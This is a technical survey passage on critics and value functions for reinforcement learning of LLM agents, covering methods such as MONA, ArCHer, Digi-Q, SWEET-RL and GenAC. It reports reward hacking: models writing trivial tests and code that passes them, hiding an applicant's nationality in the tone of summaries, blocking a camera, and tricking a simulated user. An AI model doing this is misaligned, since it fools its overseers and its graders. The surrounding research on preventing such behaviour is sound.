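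In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem in the first turn and the program in the second. The first turn earned a reward for valid and correct tests, and the second for passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA gave the same rewards but used the second turn's reward to train only the second turn. Across ten runs of each method, MONA ended with a lower recorded reward than ordinary training but a higher score on separate, better tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected how it explored.

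In another test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the summary's tone, so identical finances sounded worse for some applicants. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the decisions.

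Both language-model tests have only two turns. The evidence for longer episodes comes from a grid game in which the agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. The fully myopic agent did not learn to do this, but agents that took rewards further ahead into account did.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden nationality signals reappeared. A critic trained on returns would also violate this requirement, because its predictions carry information about later rewards back to earlier turns. MONA therefore needs a separate source of approval, such as human ratings or a model that judges the action without seeing its results.

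Under that restriction, the agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which at first looked like a blunder to expert Go players. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single turn, such as a program with the expected test answers written into it. In January 2025, its developers thought the systems of the time didn't need it and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose exploits people might be unable to detect.

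## Learning turn values from stored episodes

Observed returns are reliable training targets only while the current actor still resembles the one that produced them. PPO meets this condition by discarding old episodes and collecting new ones, which can be slow. For example, in *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained phone-control agents on parallel Android emulators that produced 1.74 episodes per minute on 64 processors. At that rate, 1,000 episodes take almost ten hours and 100,000 take about 40 days.

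A replay buffer stores past interactions, and the training algorithm repeatedly draws random samples from it, so each interaction can contribute to many updates. Zhou and colleagues built ArCHer around such a buffer, and Zhang credits their method with pioneering hierarchical reinforcement learning for language-model agents.

### What an old episode can still teach

Suppose an early version of the shopping agent clicked on the right bed but did not choose the colour, and so received a return of 0. The current agent would buy the bed correctly from that page 80% of the time, so the old return is a misleading label for the click. Collecting more returns from the old agent would not help, because they would still reflect how the old agent acts after the click.

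The record that the click led to that page from that state is still valid, whichever actor made the click. A critic can combine this fact with its current estimate of the page's value, which gives the click a target of 0.8. This is one-step bootstrapping, with its usual bias. PPO instead corrects for old data with probability ratios, but *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes how highly variable ratios and critic errors can destabilise training over many turns.

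Reusing stored episodes also calls for a critic that predicts action values. A state-value critic evaluates a click by the page that followed, so it can evaluate only clicks that have already been made. The current actor may write a different response. An action-value critic takes that response as an input, so it can score the response without sending it to the environment.

### How ArCHer trains its critic and actor

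ArCHer trains at two levels. The outer process works over whole responses, and its critic learns from stored interactions with the environment. The inner process works over tokens and, unlike the outer one, does not need the environment. The actor writes one response and the critic scores it at the end, much as a reward model scores a chatbot's response.

The critic predicts both $Q$ and $V$, and each prediction helps to train the other:

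$$J_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

$$J_V=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the buffer, $s'$ is the next state, and the bars mark delayed copies of the two predictors. In the first loss, $a$ is the stored response. In the second, the current actor $\pi$ generates a new response to a stored state, so $V$ follows the actor as it changes. Averaging over the actor's responses also avoids the search for the best possible response that classical Q-learning requires.

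Without the delayed copies, each loss could keep shifting the other's target. A step that raises $V$ on a product page also raises the target for the click that led there, which in turn raises the value of the results page. Because the network represents similar pages similarly, the value of the product page may then rise again without any new reward. The copies slow this loop by moving only a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the trained parameters $\theta$ at each step: $\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\tau)\bar\theta+\tau\theta$.

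One iteration runs as follows:

1. The actor completes 128 episodes, or 512 in WebShop, and the algorithm adds every turn to the buffer.
2. The critic takes 50 update steps on batches of 256 drawn from the buffer, and the delayed copies move after each step.
3. The actor takes three update steps. For each one, it writes new responses to stored states, and the critic calculates their advantages, $Q-V$. The update changes the log-probability of all the tokens in a response in proportion to its advantage.

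For the first 10 or 20 iterations, the algorithm skips the third step so that the actor doesn't learn from an untrained critic. As in Turn-PPO, all tokens in a response share one advantage, but here the algorithm never sends the response to the environment. When responses are long and varied, an optional token-level baseline reduces the noise. It clearly improved results in Guess My City, a game where the agent asks a simulated person questions to find out where they are from.

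Reusing stored episodes reduces interaction with the environment but requires generating more responses. If each critic step samples one new response per state, 50 steps on batches of 256 states need 12,800 responses, while the 128 episodes contain at most 2,560 turns in a game of 20 questions. Generating these responses takes little compute when each is one short question, but an agent that writes 2,000 tokens per turn would generate about 26 million tokens per iteration.

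### The theorem about turns and tokens

Zhou and colleagues also argue that bootstrapping suits turns better than tokens. Their theorem limits the mean squared error of the estimated advantages under two assumptions: the family of functions from which the critic is chosen can represent every function that its one-step targets define, and the stored data cover everything the current actor does. For responses of up to $L$ tokens and a discount of $\gamma$ per turn, the limits differ by

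$$\frac{\text{limit for a token-level critic}}{\text{limit for a turn-level critic}}=\gamma\sqrt{L}$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and 64 tokens, the factor is $0.95\times8=7.6$. Since it applies to squared errors, the typical error would differ by a factor of about 2.8.

The difference comes from how many times an error can pass from one prediction to another. A discount of 0.95 per turn gives the critic an effective horizon of 20 turns. The equivalent discount per token is about 0.9992, which gives a horizon of roughly 1,250 tokens. But the token-level critic gets $L$ times as many training examples, which offsets some of the accumulated error. The limit in the full proof has two terms, and the second differs by the larger factor $\gamma L^{3/4}$, so 7.6 is a cautious estimate of the difference.

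A higher worst-case limit doesn't prove that the actual error is higher. The theorem also assumes that both critics bootstrap at every step, so it doesn't cover token-level critics trained on observed returns, such as those in VAPO and the method of Hou and colleagues. It supports evaluating turns rather than tokens when the critic learns from old transitions, but it doesn't show which is better for PPO.

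### ArCHer's experiments

In most of the 2024 experiments, the actor was GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters, and the critic was RoBERTa, a small text encoder. In Twenty Questions, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for each question that doesn't name the word. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise the average return just above −17. ArCHer reached that level with fewer than 1,000, which Zhou and colleagues describe as at least a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

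The settings in the paper's appendix make this ratio uncertain. They list 20 critic-only iterations of 128 episodes for this game, or 2,560 episodes before the actor starts training. The figure of 1,000 may leave out this warm-up, and including it would bring the ratio closer to 30. PPO also used 0.95 for both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. If these applied to each token, a reward 50 tokens away counted for less than 8% of its value, in a game that can last 20 questions. Li and colleagues later found that token-level PPO for agents needs both settings at 1. Some of ArCHer's lead may therefore come from poorly chosen PPO settings.

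On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer outperformed GPT-3.5 given either of two kinds of expert-written prompt. The online experiments used only 100 shopping instructions, so GPT-2 had been trained on the tasks, while GPT-3.5 had only the examples in its prompt.

The ablations give more direct evidence about reuse. In Guess My City, training was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 episodes, probably because the critic overfitted to them. Larger buffers fixed this, though increases beyond a certain size made no meaningful difference. In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on observed returns from the three latest actors. This version learned faster at first but did not improve reliably.

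In Guess My City, the agent also learned to hack the reward by tricking the simulated person into naming the city. Zhou and colleagues then replaced any answer that contained the name with a refusal, but some episodes still ended in meaningless repetition that the simulated person accepted as a question.

The largest actor, Mistral 7B, learned much faster than GPT-2 and needed no initial fine-tuning, but the test used a version of Twenty Questions with only 10 possible words.

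### Why actors exploit overestimated values

A critic can misjudge responses that haven't been tried, and an actor trained to maximise the critic's scores will favour responses that are scored too high. Suppose 16 possible responses are all worth 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the 16 predictions will be about 0.68 on average. If the actor learns to write that response, $V$ rises towards 0.68, and bootstrapping passes the overestimate to earlier turns.

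ArCHer reduces this by training two versions of $Q$ and $V$ and using the smaller prediction of each pair. If the two critics made independent errors, the highest score in the example would fall to about 0.59. But ArCHer's critics share one encoder, so their errors probably coincide more often, making the correction weaker.

Online training has another remedy, because the actor eventually tries the overvalued response and the disappointing result enters the buffer. In offline training, which uses a fixed set of episodes, no such correction arrives. ArCHer's offline variant therefore keeps both models close to the stored responses. It replaces the loss for $V$ with expectile regression, a technique from an earlier algorithm called implicit Q-learning:

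$$L(V)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[w\,\big(\bar Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } \bar Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This $\tau$ is a different parameter from the one used to update the delayed copies. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the stored responses. A higher $\tau$ penalises underestimates more, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best stored response. If half of the stored clicks on the results page are worth 0.8 and half are worth 0.2, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.74 at $\tau=0.9$. No setting can push $V$ above 0.8, because the loss uses only responses in the data.

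The actor then learns by advantage-weighted regression. It imitates stored responses, weighting each by $\exp(\beta A)$, where a larger $\beta$ favours high advantages more strongly. With $\beta=5$, the click worth 0.8 gets about 20 times the weight of the click worth 0.2. The actor can improve on the agent that collected the data, but training doesn't directly reward it for writing responses that aren't in the data.

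Zhou and colleagues compared several combinations on stored games of Twenty Questions:

| Critic | Actor's training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile regression | Advantage-weighted imitation | −14.1 |
| Average value of stored responses | Advantage-weighted imitation | −14.5 |
| Expectile regression | Policy gradient plus imitation | −15.3 |
| Expectile regression | Policy gradient alone | −20 |
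| None | Imitation of the best episodes | −15.4 |
| None | Imitation of all episodes | −16.8 |

The policy gradient alone led to the lowest possible score, as one would expect if the actor moved toward responses that the critic overvalued. Expectile regression added only 0.4 points, less than half a question per game. When Zhou and colleagues tried it online, learning became faster in a simple text adventure but less stable in Twenty Questions.

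### From DigiRL to Digi-Q

DigiRL, by some of the same researchers, did not learn action values. Bai and colleagues argued that methods that do need several networks and delayed copies, can learn slowly and are sensitive to their settings. Their agent, with 1.3 billion parameters, received screenshots from an Android phone and responded with taps, swipes and text. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the agent had completed the task, with an average error of 2.8% compared with human judges.

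DigiRL's critics predict only state values, and they learn from observed outcomes. One critic scores task instructions and helps to select episodes in which the agent did better than expected. The other selects turns within those episodes. For every turn $h$ before the last, its advantage estimate is

$$A_h=w_hR+(1-w_hR)\big(V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)\big),\qquad w_h=\lambda^{H-h}$$

where $R$ is the final reward of 0 or 1 and $H$ is the maximum number of turns. The actor imitates only turns with an advantage above $1/H$. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in an episode that later succeeds, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and $w_h$ is 0.3. The advantage is $0.3+0.7\times(-0.5)=-0.05$, so the actor doesn't imitate that turn.

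On web-shopping tasks, training with these critics raised the agent's success rate from 17.7% to 67.2%, while imitating successful episodes without them raised it to 57.8%. Both methods used about 500 stored and 1,000 new episodes. With about 1,500 stored episodes and no new ones, both reached only 45.8%, so collecting new episodes mattered more than using the critics.

Stored transitions become outdated when a website redesigns its pages, even though they stay valid when the actor changes, and no critic can correct for this. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on episodes from 1–3 June 2024 and tested it from 7 to 11 June. Its performance gradually fell as websites and apps changed, while an agent that kept training did not decline.

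Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, returned to action values and trained an agent entirely from stored episodes. They first had to fix the critic's input. Features from an off-the-shelf vision-language model described the screen well but barely reflected the proposed action, so $Q$ was almost the same for every action. The blog post *Can Language Models Be Critic Functions?* calls this action-blindness. State-value critics don't have this problem, and *Generalizable Value Functions and Emotions (?)*, another post on the same site, describes comparing actions as much harder than evaluating states.

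Digi-Q first fine-tunes the vision-language model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen. It then freezes the model, so that bootstrapping can't change its features, and trains a small network on those features with ArCHer's two losses. This network has about 1% of the parameters, so updates take little compute. To train the actor, Digi-Q samples 16 actions for each stored state from a model that imitates the original agent. The actor learns to imitate the action with the highest $Q$ if its advantage is positive. This limits how much the actor can exploit errors in $Q$, because all the candidates resemble actions in the data.

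With 1,296 stored episodes, Digi-Q succeeded at 58.0% of web-shopping test tasks, compared with 47.6% for DigiRL trained offline and 57.3% for DigiRL with new interaction. On a more general set of tasks, the three scores were 71.2%, 59.0% and 74.5%. Replacing individual components lowered the web-shopping score considerably:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Digi-Q | 58.0 |
| Features from two smaller models | 47.6 |
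| Vision-language features without fine-tuning | 31.9 |
| Critic trained on observed returns | 37.5 |
| Actor trained by policy gradient | 37.5 |
| Actor trained by advantage-weighted regression | 19.4 |
| Agent that collected the data | 25.0 |

The result for observed returns conflicts with the evidence from PPO, where return targets worked well for the critic. Outdated episodes can't explain the result, because a single agent had collected all the data. Bai and colleagues attribute it to noise, which is plausible when a critic has only 1,296 outcomes to learn from. Bootstrapping lets the critic combine information about similar screens from different episodes.

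Advantage-weighted regression did best in ArCHer's offline test, but in Digi-Q it left the agent worse than it started, while the policy gradient improved the agent. The tasks, data and critics all differ, so neither study establishes a general ranking of ways to train the actor. There is stronger evidence that comparing several actions helps, since Digi-Q improved steadily as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16.

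### New tasks and larger models

Later papers reuse parts of this design. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the offline training method, which combines turn-level $Q$ and $V$, expectile regression and weighted imitation. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) also learns off-policy from single transitions, but its critic outputs text.

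The largest recent test of ArCHer is less encouraging. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to identify the object a shopper means. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each clarifying question subtracts 0.1. The model was first trained to imitate an oracle and scored 0.938. Further training with an adapted version of ArCHer lowered the score to 0.918, mostly because the agent answered too early. When two questions were necessary, it asked exactly two in 64.7% of episodes, down from 89.1%. The oracle was already close to optimal, so the test could reveal damage from training much more easily than improvement.

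Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, freezes the model that writes questions and answers. A critic only chooses between one question and one answer, and it is trained toward the average of a one-step TD target and the observed return. BACE scored 0.940, but its critic also receives a count of the objects still possible, which a program computes from the replies. Over 99% of its decisions follow the rule "ask while more than one remains", so the score is weak evidence of how well such a critic would learn a harder choice.

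There is little evidence on whether turn values carry over to new tasks. Digi-Q's test instructions were new, but they came from the same two task collections as its training data. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) provides a much broader set of tasks on live websites. Agents trained on these tasks did well on sites they had not seen, but the *WebGym* supplement attributes this to a simple policy-gradient algorithm, so the result shows that the actor's skills transfer, not that a critic's values do. A direct test would freeze a critic after training and compare its predictions with success rates on unfamiliar tasks. It would also have to keep the actor fixed. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), which studies critics that choose among sampled actions, notes that the theoretical guarantee of improvement applies to the critic of the actor being improved.

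WebGym's developers have also written a simplified "ArCHer PPO", described in the blog post *Are Value Functions Generalizable?*. It keeps ArCHer's turn-level critic, but this critic predicts only state values and trains on observed returns. The method trains the critic before calculating the advantages, then updates the actor with PPO. Training the critic first is fairly safe in the original ArCHer, because the critic learns from a large buffer and the actor then generates new responses. With PPO, the critic would train on the same episodes it then evaluates, which risks the overfitting that Schulman and colleagues warned about.

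No published test of the full ArCHer design seems to have used an actor with more than 7 billion parameters. The much larger GLM-5.2 was trained with a critic, but on recent episodes instead of a long-term buffer. Digi-Q describes online use as an open problem even at small scale, because the actor drifts away from the data the critic learned from. According to the paper, online use will probably require a more robust critic and a faster training system.

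## Which models serve as critics

ArCHer's critic was a small text encoder, and Digi-Q's critic had about 1% of its model's parameters. PPO for language models usually starts with a much larger critic, a second copy of the actor that outputs a number.

Shan and colleagues estimate that a critic the same size as the actor adds 80% to the computation. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes 6. The actor generates the text, recomputes its probabilities and trains on it, which takes 10 operations in total. The critic reads the text and trains on it, which adds 8. The critic also needs its own memory for weights, gradients and optimiser data. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure, a 7-billion-parameter critic adds about 112 gigabytes.

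A critic's share of training time can be smaller than its share of the arithmetic. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter actor, Chen and colleagues found that a full-size critic took about a quarter of the time in each training step, although by the count above it does 44% of the arithmetic. Its share of the time is smaller because generating text one token at a time is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved, and the agent also has to wait for the environment.

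### Smaller critics

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each of which refines the output of the one before. The actor in these tests has 28 blocks. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two, along with the input and normalisation layers, and trains all of them. Chen and colleagues compared it with critics of 8 and 28 blocks:

| Blocks in the critic | ALFWorld: seconds per step | ALFWorld: share of step | WebShop: seconds per step | WebShop: share of step |
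|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.7 | 3.8% | 7.9 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 60.7 | 9.8% | 22.5 | 9.7% |
| 28 | 152.0 | 25.6% | 92.2 | 27.8% |

The two-block critic took 87% less time than the full one on ALFWorld and 91% less on WebShop. On ALFWorld, this would shorten the whole training step by about a fifth. The WebShop figure is less certain because the two runs used different machines.

The actor trained with the two-block critic also had the highest success rate on both benchmarks. Each depth had only one training run, so this doesn't establish that shallow critics are better. The learning rate may also have favoured the small critic. VETTA sets the critic's rate to $10^{-5}$, ten times the actor's, and the trial runs for *T1* went badly wrong at that ratio with a much larger model. When Shan and colleagues tuned critics of different sizes, the best rate fell from $10^{-5}$ at 0.6 billion parameters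 to $10^{-6}$ at 8 and 14 billion. If all of VETTA's critics used the same rate, it may have been too high for the full-size one.

The evidence that a smaller critic saves resources is stronger than the evidence that it improves performance. Using 7-billion-parameter actors, VETTA with a two-block critic reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 52.2% on ScienceWorld, while Turn-PPO with a full-size critic reached 94.3% and 50.7%. VETTA also combines turn-level and token-level credit, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the shallower critic alone, but it clearly still performed well with a small critic.

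VETTA needs values for both turns and tokens, and Chen and colleagues tested three ways to produce them with the 1.5-billion-parameter actor:

| Critic | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate two-block critics | 89.3 | 58.4 |
| One two-block critic with a single output | 91.4 | 65.0 |
| One two-block critic with two outputs | 93.6 | 72.8 |

The separate critics have about twice as many parameters and did worst. On WebShop, a critic trained only on token values gave poor results on its own (44.8%), so the separate token critic probably hurt the combination. A single output must fit two different targets at the start of each turn. For example, a success reward of 10 that comes ten turns later counts as 10 in the undiscounted token calculation but only about 6 in the turn calculation, which discounts by 0.95 per turn.

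A critic can also be a different kind of network from the actor. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to play Super Mario Land, where a level can take more than 100 turns. In each turn the model describes the screen, reasons about it and chooses up to two buttons. The critic is a small convolutional network, an image network long used for Atari games. It predicts one value per turn from the current screen and does not receive the actor's text as input.

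Each turn, the game rewards the agent for how far Mario moves forward. Shi and colleagues discount rewards by 0.95 per turn, so a reward 20 turns away keeps 36% of its value and one 100 turns away keeps 0.6%. Although the episodes are long, the critic mainly has to predict how far Mario will get in the next few dozen turns, and seeing the gaps and enemies on the screen helps a lot with that.

In a test on one difficult stretch of the first level, with at most 80 turns per episode, PPO with this critic learned much faster and more steadily than methods without one. Of the critic-free versions, only GRPO with a single score per episode improved noticeably. The comparison with Reinforce++ best isolates the critic's effect, because Reinforce++ uses the same discounted returns as the PPO version but subtracts the batch average instead of the critic's prediction. Shi and colleagues didn't try a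 large critic, so the test doesn't measure what a language model would have added as the critic.

They also discard every turn with a negative advantage, which they call positive-advantage filtering. If $\tilde A_t$ is the return minus the critic's prediction, the actor receives

$$\hat A_t=\frac{\max(\tilde A_t,0)}{\sigma_+}$$

where $\sigma_+$ is the standard deviation of the positive advantages in the batch. DigiRL's actor also imitated only turns above a threshold. Filtering made PPO more stable in the Mario test, but it changes what the actor learns. Suppose a safe jump always has an advantage of 0.1, while a risky one has +1 in 40% of attempts and −1 in the rest. The risky jump's true average is −0.2, but after filtering it is 0.4, so training favours it over the safe jump.

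After brief supervised training and reinforcement learning on five levels, the model advanced an average of 1,512 distance units out of a possible 2,316, up from 270. A convolutional network was much less suited to use as the actor. Trained from scratch on the same difficult stretch, it needed about twice as many samples as the vision-language model, even with a hand-picked set of eight button combinations.

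*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses several small critics, each trained on a different part of the prompts. When the critics agree about a state, the method removes the advantage from the actor's update, on the grounds that the actor has little left to learn there. When they disagree strongly, it leaves the state out of the entropy bonus, a term that encourages the actor to vary its choices. Agreement is an imperfect signal, because small critics can make the same mistakes. The paper reports results on mathematics problems, where the environment adds nothing between the actor's tokens.

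Chen and colleagues mention POISE, a 2026 method, among ways to reduce the critic's computation. POISE fits small value probes to the actor's own internal representations. The actor computes these anyway, so the critic adds very little work. But a probe can use only the information those representations contain, and they change as the actor trains, so the probe has to be updated too.

### Critics that see more than the actor

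Developers can give a critic more information instead of more layers. The critic is needed only during training, when developers may know things the agent can't see, such as the correct answer. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic such information to train agents that work with a person over several turns.

The ColBench benchmark has two kinds of task. In the programming tasks, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and can ask questions before it submits code. A language model that can see a reference solution plays the user and answers the questions. After at most 10 rounds, the agent earns 1 if its code passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the web-design tasks, the agent writes a page, and the simulated user describes how it differs from a reference page. The reward is the similarity between the two pages.

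The critic reads the conversation and the reference solution $c$, while the actor reads only the conversation. The critic doesn't estimate $V$ or $Q$. It is a language model that scores a response by how much more likely it finds each token than a frozen copy of the initial model does, averaged over the response's $L$ tokens:

$$A_\phi(s_t,a_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_{t,k}\mid s_t,a_{t,<k},c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_{t,k}\mid s_t,a_{t,<k},c)}$$

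Nobody labels individual turns. The training data are pairs of stored episodes for the same task, one with a higher reward (+) than the other (−). The loss pushes the critic to give the better episode the higher total:

$$L(\phi)=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_tA_\phi(s_t^+,a_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_tA_\phi(s_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability, and $\beta$ scales the difference. Comparing totals makes sense because, if nothing is discounted and the environment isn't random, the true advantages in an episode add up to the return minus the value at the start. Two attempts at the same task share that starting value, so the difference between their sums equals the difference between their returns.

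The critic then creates preferences for single turns. For each stored conversation, the actor writes 16 possible next responses and the critic ranks them. The algorithm randomly picks one response from the top half and one from the bottom half. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked response more likely relative to the other. This stage needs no new conversations.

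Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15,000 stored programming episodes and 6,000 web-design episodes. A web-design "win" means the agent's page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's.

| Method | Programming success (%) | Web-design wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitating successful episodes | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO on whole episodes, no critic | 34.4 | 42.8 |
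| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference | 31.2 | |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a number-valued output | 36.2 | |
| SWEET-RL, no averaging over tokens | 3.6 | |

Giving the critic the reference solution raised the programming success rate by 9.2 points. Without it, training with the critic gave a lower success rate than DPO, which uses no critic. SWEET-RL's 6-point lead over DPO on 1,000 test tasks is about three times its standard error, not counting variation between training runs. Its lead in web design is less certain because there were only 500 test tasks. The critic also needs enough data. When trained on 3,000 episodes, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole episodes.

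Hidden information helps because it can answer questions that the conversation doesn't. If the agent asks how the function should treat empty input, a critic with access to the reference solution can check whether the code has a special case for it, while a critic with only the conversation must guess whether this matters. The critic with the reference is also a valid baseline for a policy gradient, because the reference solution exists before the agent acts and doesn't depend on the agent's choices.

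The same information can mislead when the critic's scores are turned into rankings. Suppose the person wants one of two date formats, each equally often, and the agent can guess either one or ask. Asking succeeds 95% of the time and guessing 50%. A critic given the correct format scores the right guess 1, the question 0.95 and the wrong guess 0. If the actor's 16 responses are split evenly among the three, the question ranks in the middle, so it is preferred about as often as it is rejected. Each guess is preferred in half of the tasks and rejected in the other half. Over many tasks, training would not favour asking.

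A policy gradient avoids this because it uses the sizes of the advantages. Over many tasks, asking would average 0.95 and each guess 0.5. SWEET-RL's good results suggest that the problem wasn't severe on ColBench, where a function of up to 50 lines leaves many details open, so guessing them all correctly is rare. The problem could matter more in tasks with one or two unknowns.

### Critics that reason before they score

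Shan and colleagues argue that the usual critic fails because it must predict in a single pass. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to its input, and theorists have shown that this limits it to TC⁰, the class of problems solvable in a fixed number of highly parallel steps. They have also built decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If P is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute all those values in one pass, however wide it is. Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because each new token can build on the ones before it.

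The theorem concerns exact values for the best possible actor in specially constructed problems. PPO needs approximate values for the current actor on ordinary tasks, which may be much easier to estimate. Still, by the theorem's argument, making one-pass critics larger should improve them little, which matches what Shan and colleagues found when they compared critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

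GenAC instead keeps the language model's normal output. The critic reads a problem and a partial solution, reasons for about 300 tokens, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the algorithm divides by 10. The critic repeats this after each segment of the actor's answer, about every 120 tokens. Its prompt also includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on the actor that will finish it.

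The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains with reinforcement learning, where predicting $\hat v$ when the outcome is $r$ earns a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$. The expected reward is highest when the prediction equals the true chance of success. Most of the critic's accuracy comes from reinforcement learning. On a test set of partial solutions, the mean squared error was 0.137 after imitation and 0.051 after reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, it was 0.056. GPT-5 scored 0.129 with the same prompt, about twice the error of a trained one-pass critic, so skill at mathematics doesn't make a model good at predicting how another model will do.

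Once trained, the generative critic beat a one-pass critic in several tests:

| Test | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, problems like the training set | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, GPQA (science questions) | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Picks the best of 2 continuations | 60% | 71% |
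| Picks the best of 8 continuations | 20% | 33% |

The improvement was largest on unfamiliar problems. Neither critic is reliable at choosing among eight continuations, where random choice would be right 12.5% of the time. Removing information about the actor from the prompt raised the generative critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058, so that information explains only part of the lead.

The actor gained less. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. With VC-PPO, which uses a one-pass critic, the model averaged 50.9% over three runs, and with GRPO it averaged 50.0%. The GenAC result comes from a single run, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.2%. GenAC's lead over VC-PPO comes almost entirely from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems. On three of the other four benchmarks, GenAC scored slightly below VC-PPO's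 average.

Shan and colleagues calculate that GenAC needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Their calculation counts generated tokens the same as tokens the model only reads, so the difference in time may be larger. Making 5 predictions per answer instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's computation to about 2.1 times GRPO's, but they did not test how well the actor would learn with fewer predictions.

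For agents, the added computation could be modest if the critic reasoned only once per turn. A SWE-bench episode of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens would need about 19,000 tokens of critic reasoning, adding 15% to the tokens the critic processes. This estimate assumes the critic can reuse its processing of the shared history, since rereading it from the start every turn would take far more computation. Shan and colleagues tested their critics only on single answers to mathematics and science questions.

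### Critics that answer in words

GenAC's critic reasons its way to a number, and the actor learns only from that number. The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC) instead writes a critique that helps improve a response, and the actor learns from the improved response. NLAC uses one language model as actor, critic and editor, with a different prompt for each role.

The critic reads the history and the agent's latest action. It predicts in a few sentences what will happen next, states whether the action was optimal and, if not, suggests an improvement. To train it, the researchers replaced the usual one-step target, $r+\gamma V(s')$, with a version in words:

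1. The algorithm takes a stored action and the observation that followed.
2. A delayed copy of the model reads both and describes how the episode will probably continue.
3. The copy combines the observation and this description into one account of the future, giving more weight to what happens first, and judges the action.
4. The critic learns to write the same evaluation without seeing the observation.

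The observation corresponds to the reward and next state, the description corresponds to $V(s')$, and the emphasis on early events corresponds to the discount. As in ArCHer, the critic can learn from old episodes.

The actor proposes an action, the critic evaluates it, and the model rewrites the action in light of the critique. Instead of using a policy gradient, the actor then learns to produce the rewritten action directly from the history. In one example, a customer-service agent is about to change an order, which the rules allow only once. The critic predicts that the customer will ask for another change and that this second change will fail. In the rewritten action, the agent first asks whether the customer wants to change anything else. With only a low score, the actor could have learned to avoid the original action, but it would have had to find the better one by chance.

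The NLAC experiments used a game of 20 Questions and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with tools. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. On τ-bench, the agents trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks test whether their skills carry over.

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | Best of several sampled actions | NLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 20 Questions | 17.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
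| 7 billion, τ-bench retail | 31 | 32 | 29 | 42 |
| 7 billion, τ-bench airline | 14 | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| 32 billion, 20 Questions | 24.0 | 25.6 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| 32 billion, τ-bench retail | 52 | 49 | 51 | 56 |
| 32 billion, τ-bench airline | 41 | 39 | 36 | 43 |

In the fourth column, the actor imitates the sampled action that gets the best critique, with no rewriting. This method did almost as well as NLAC in 20 Questions but clearly worse on τ-bench retail, where the actor may rarely propose a good next step. On hard mathematics problems, which take a single turn, the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better with PPO than with NLAC.

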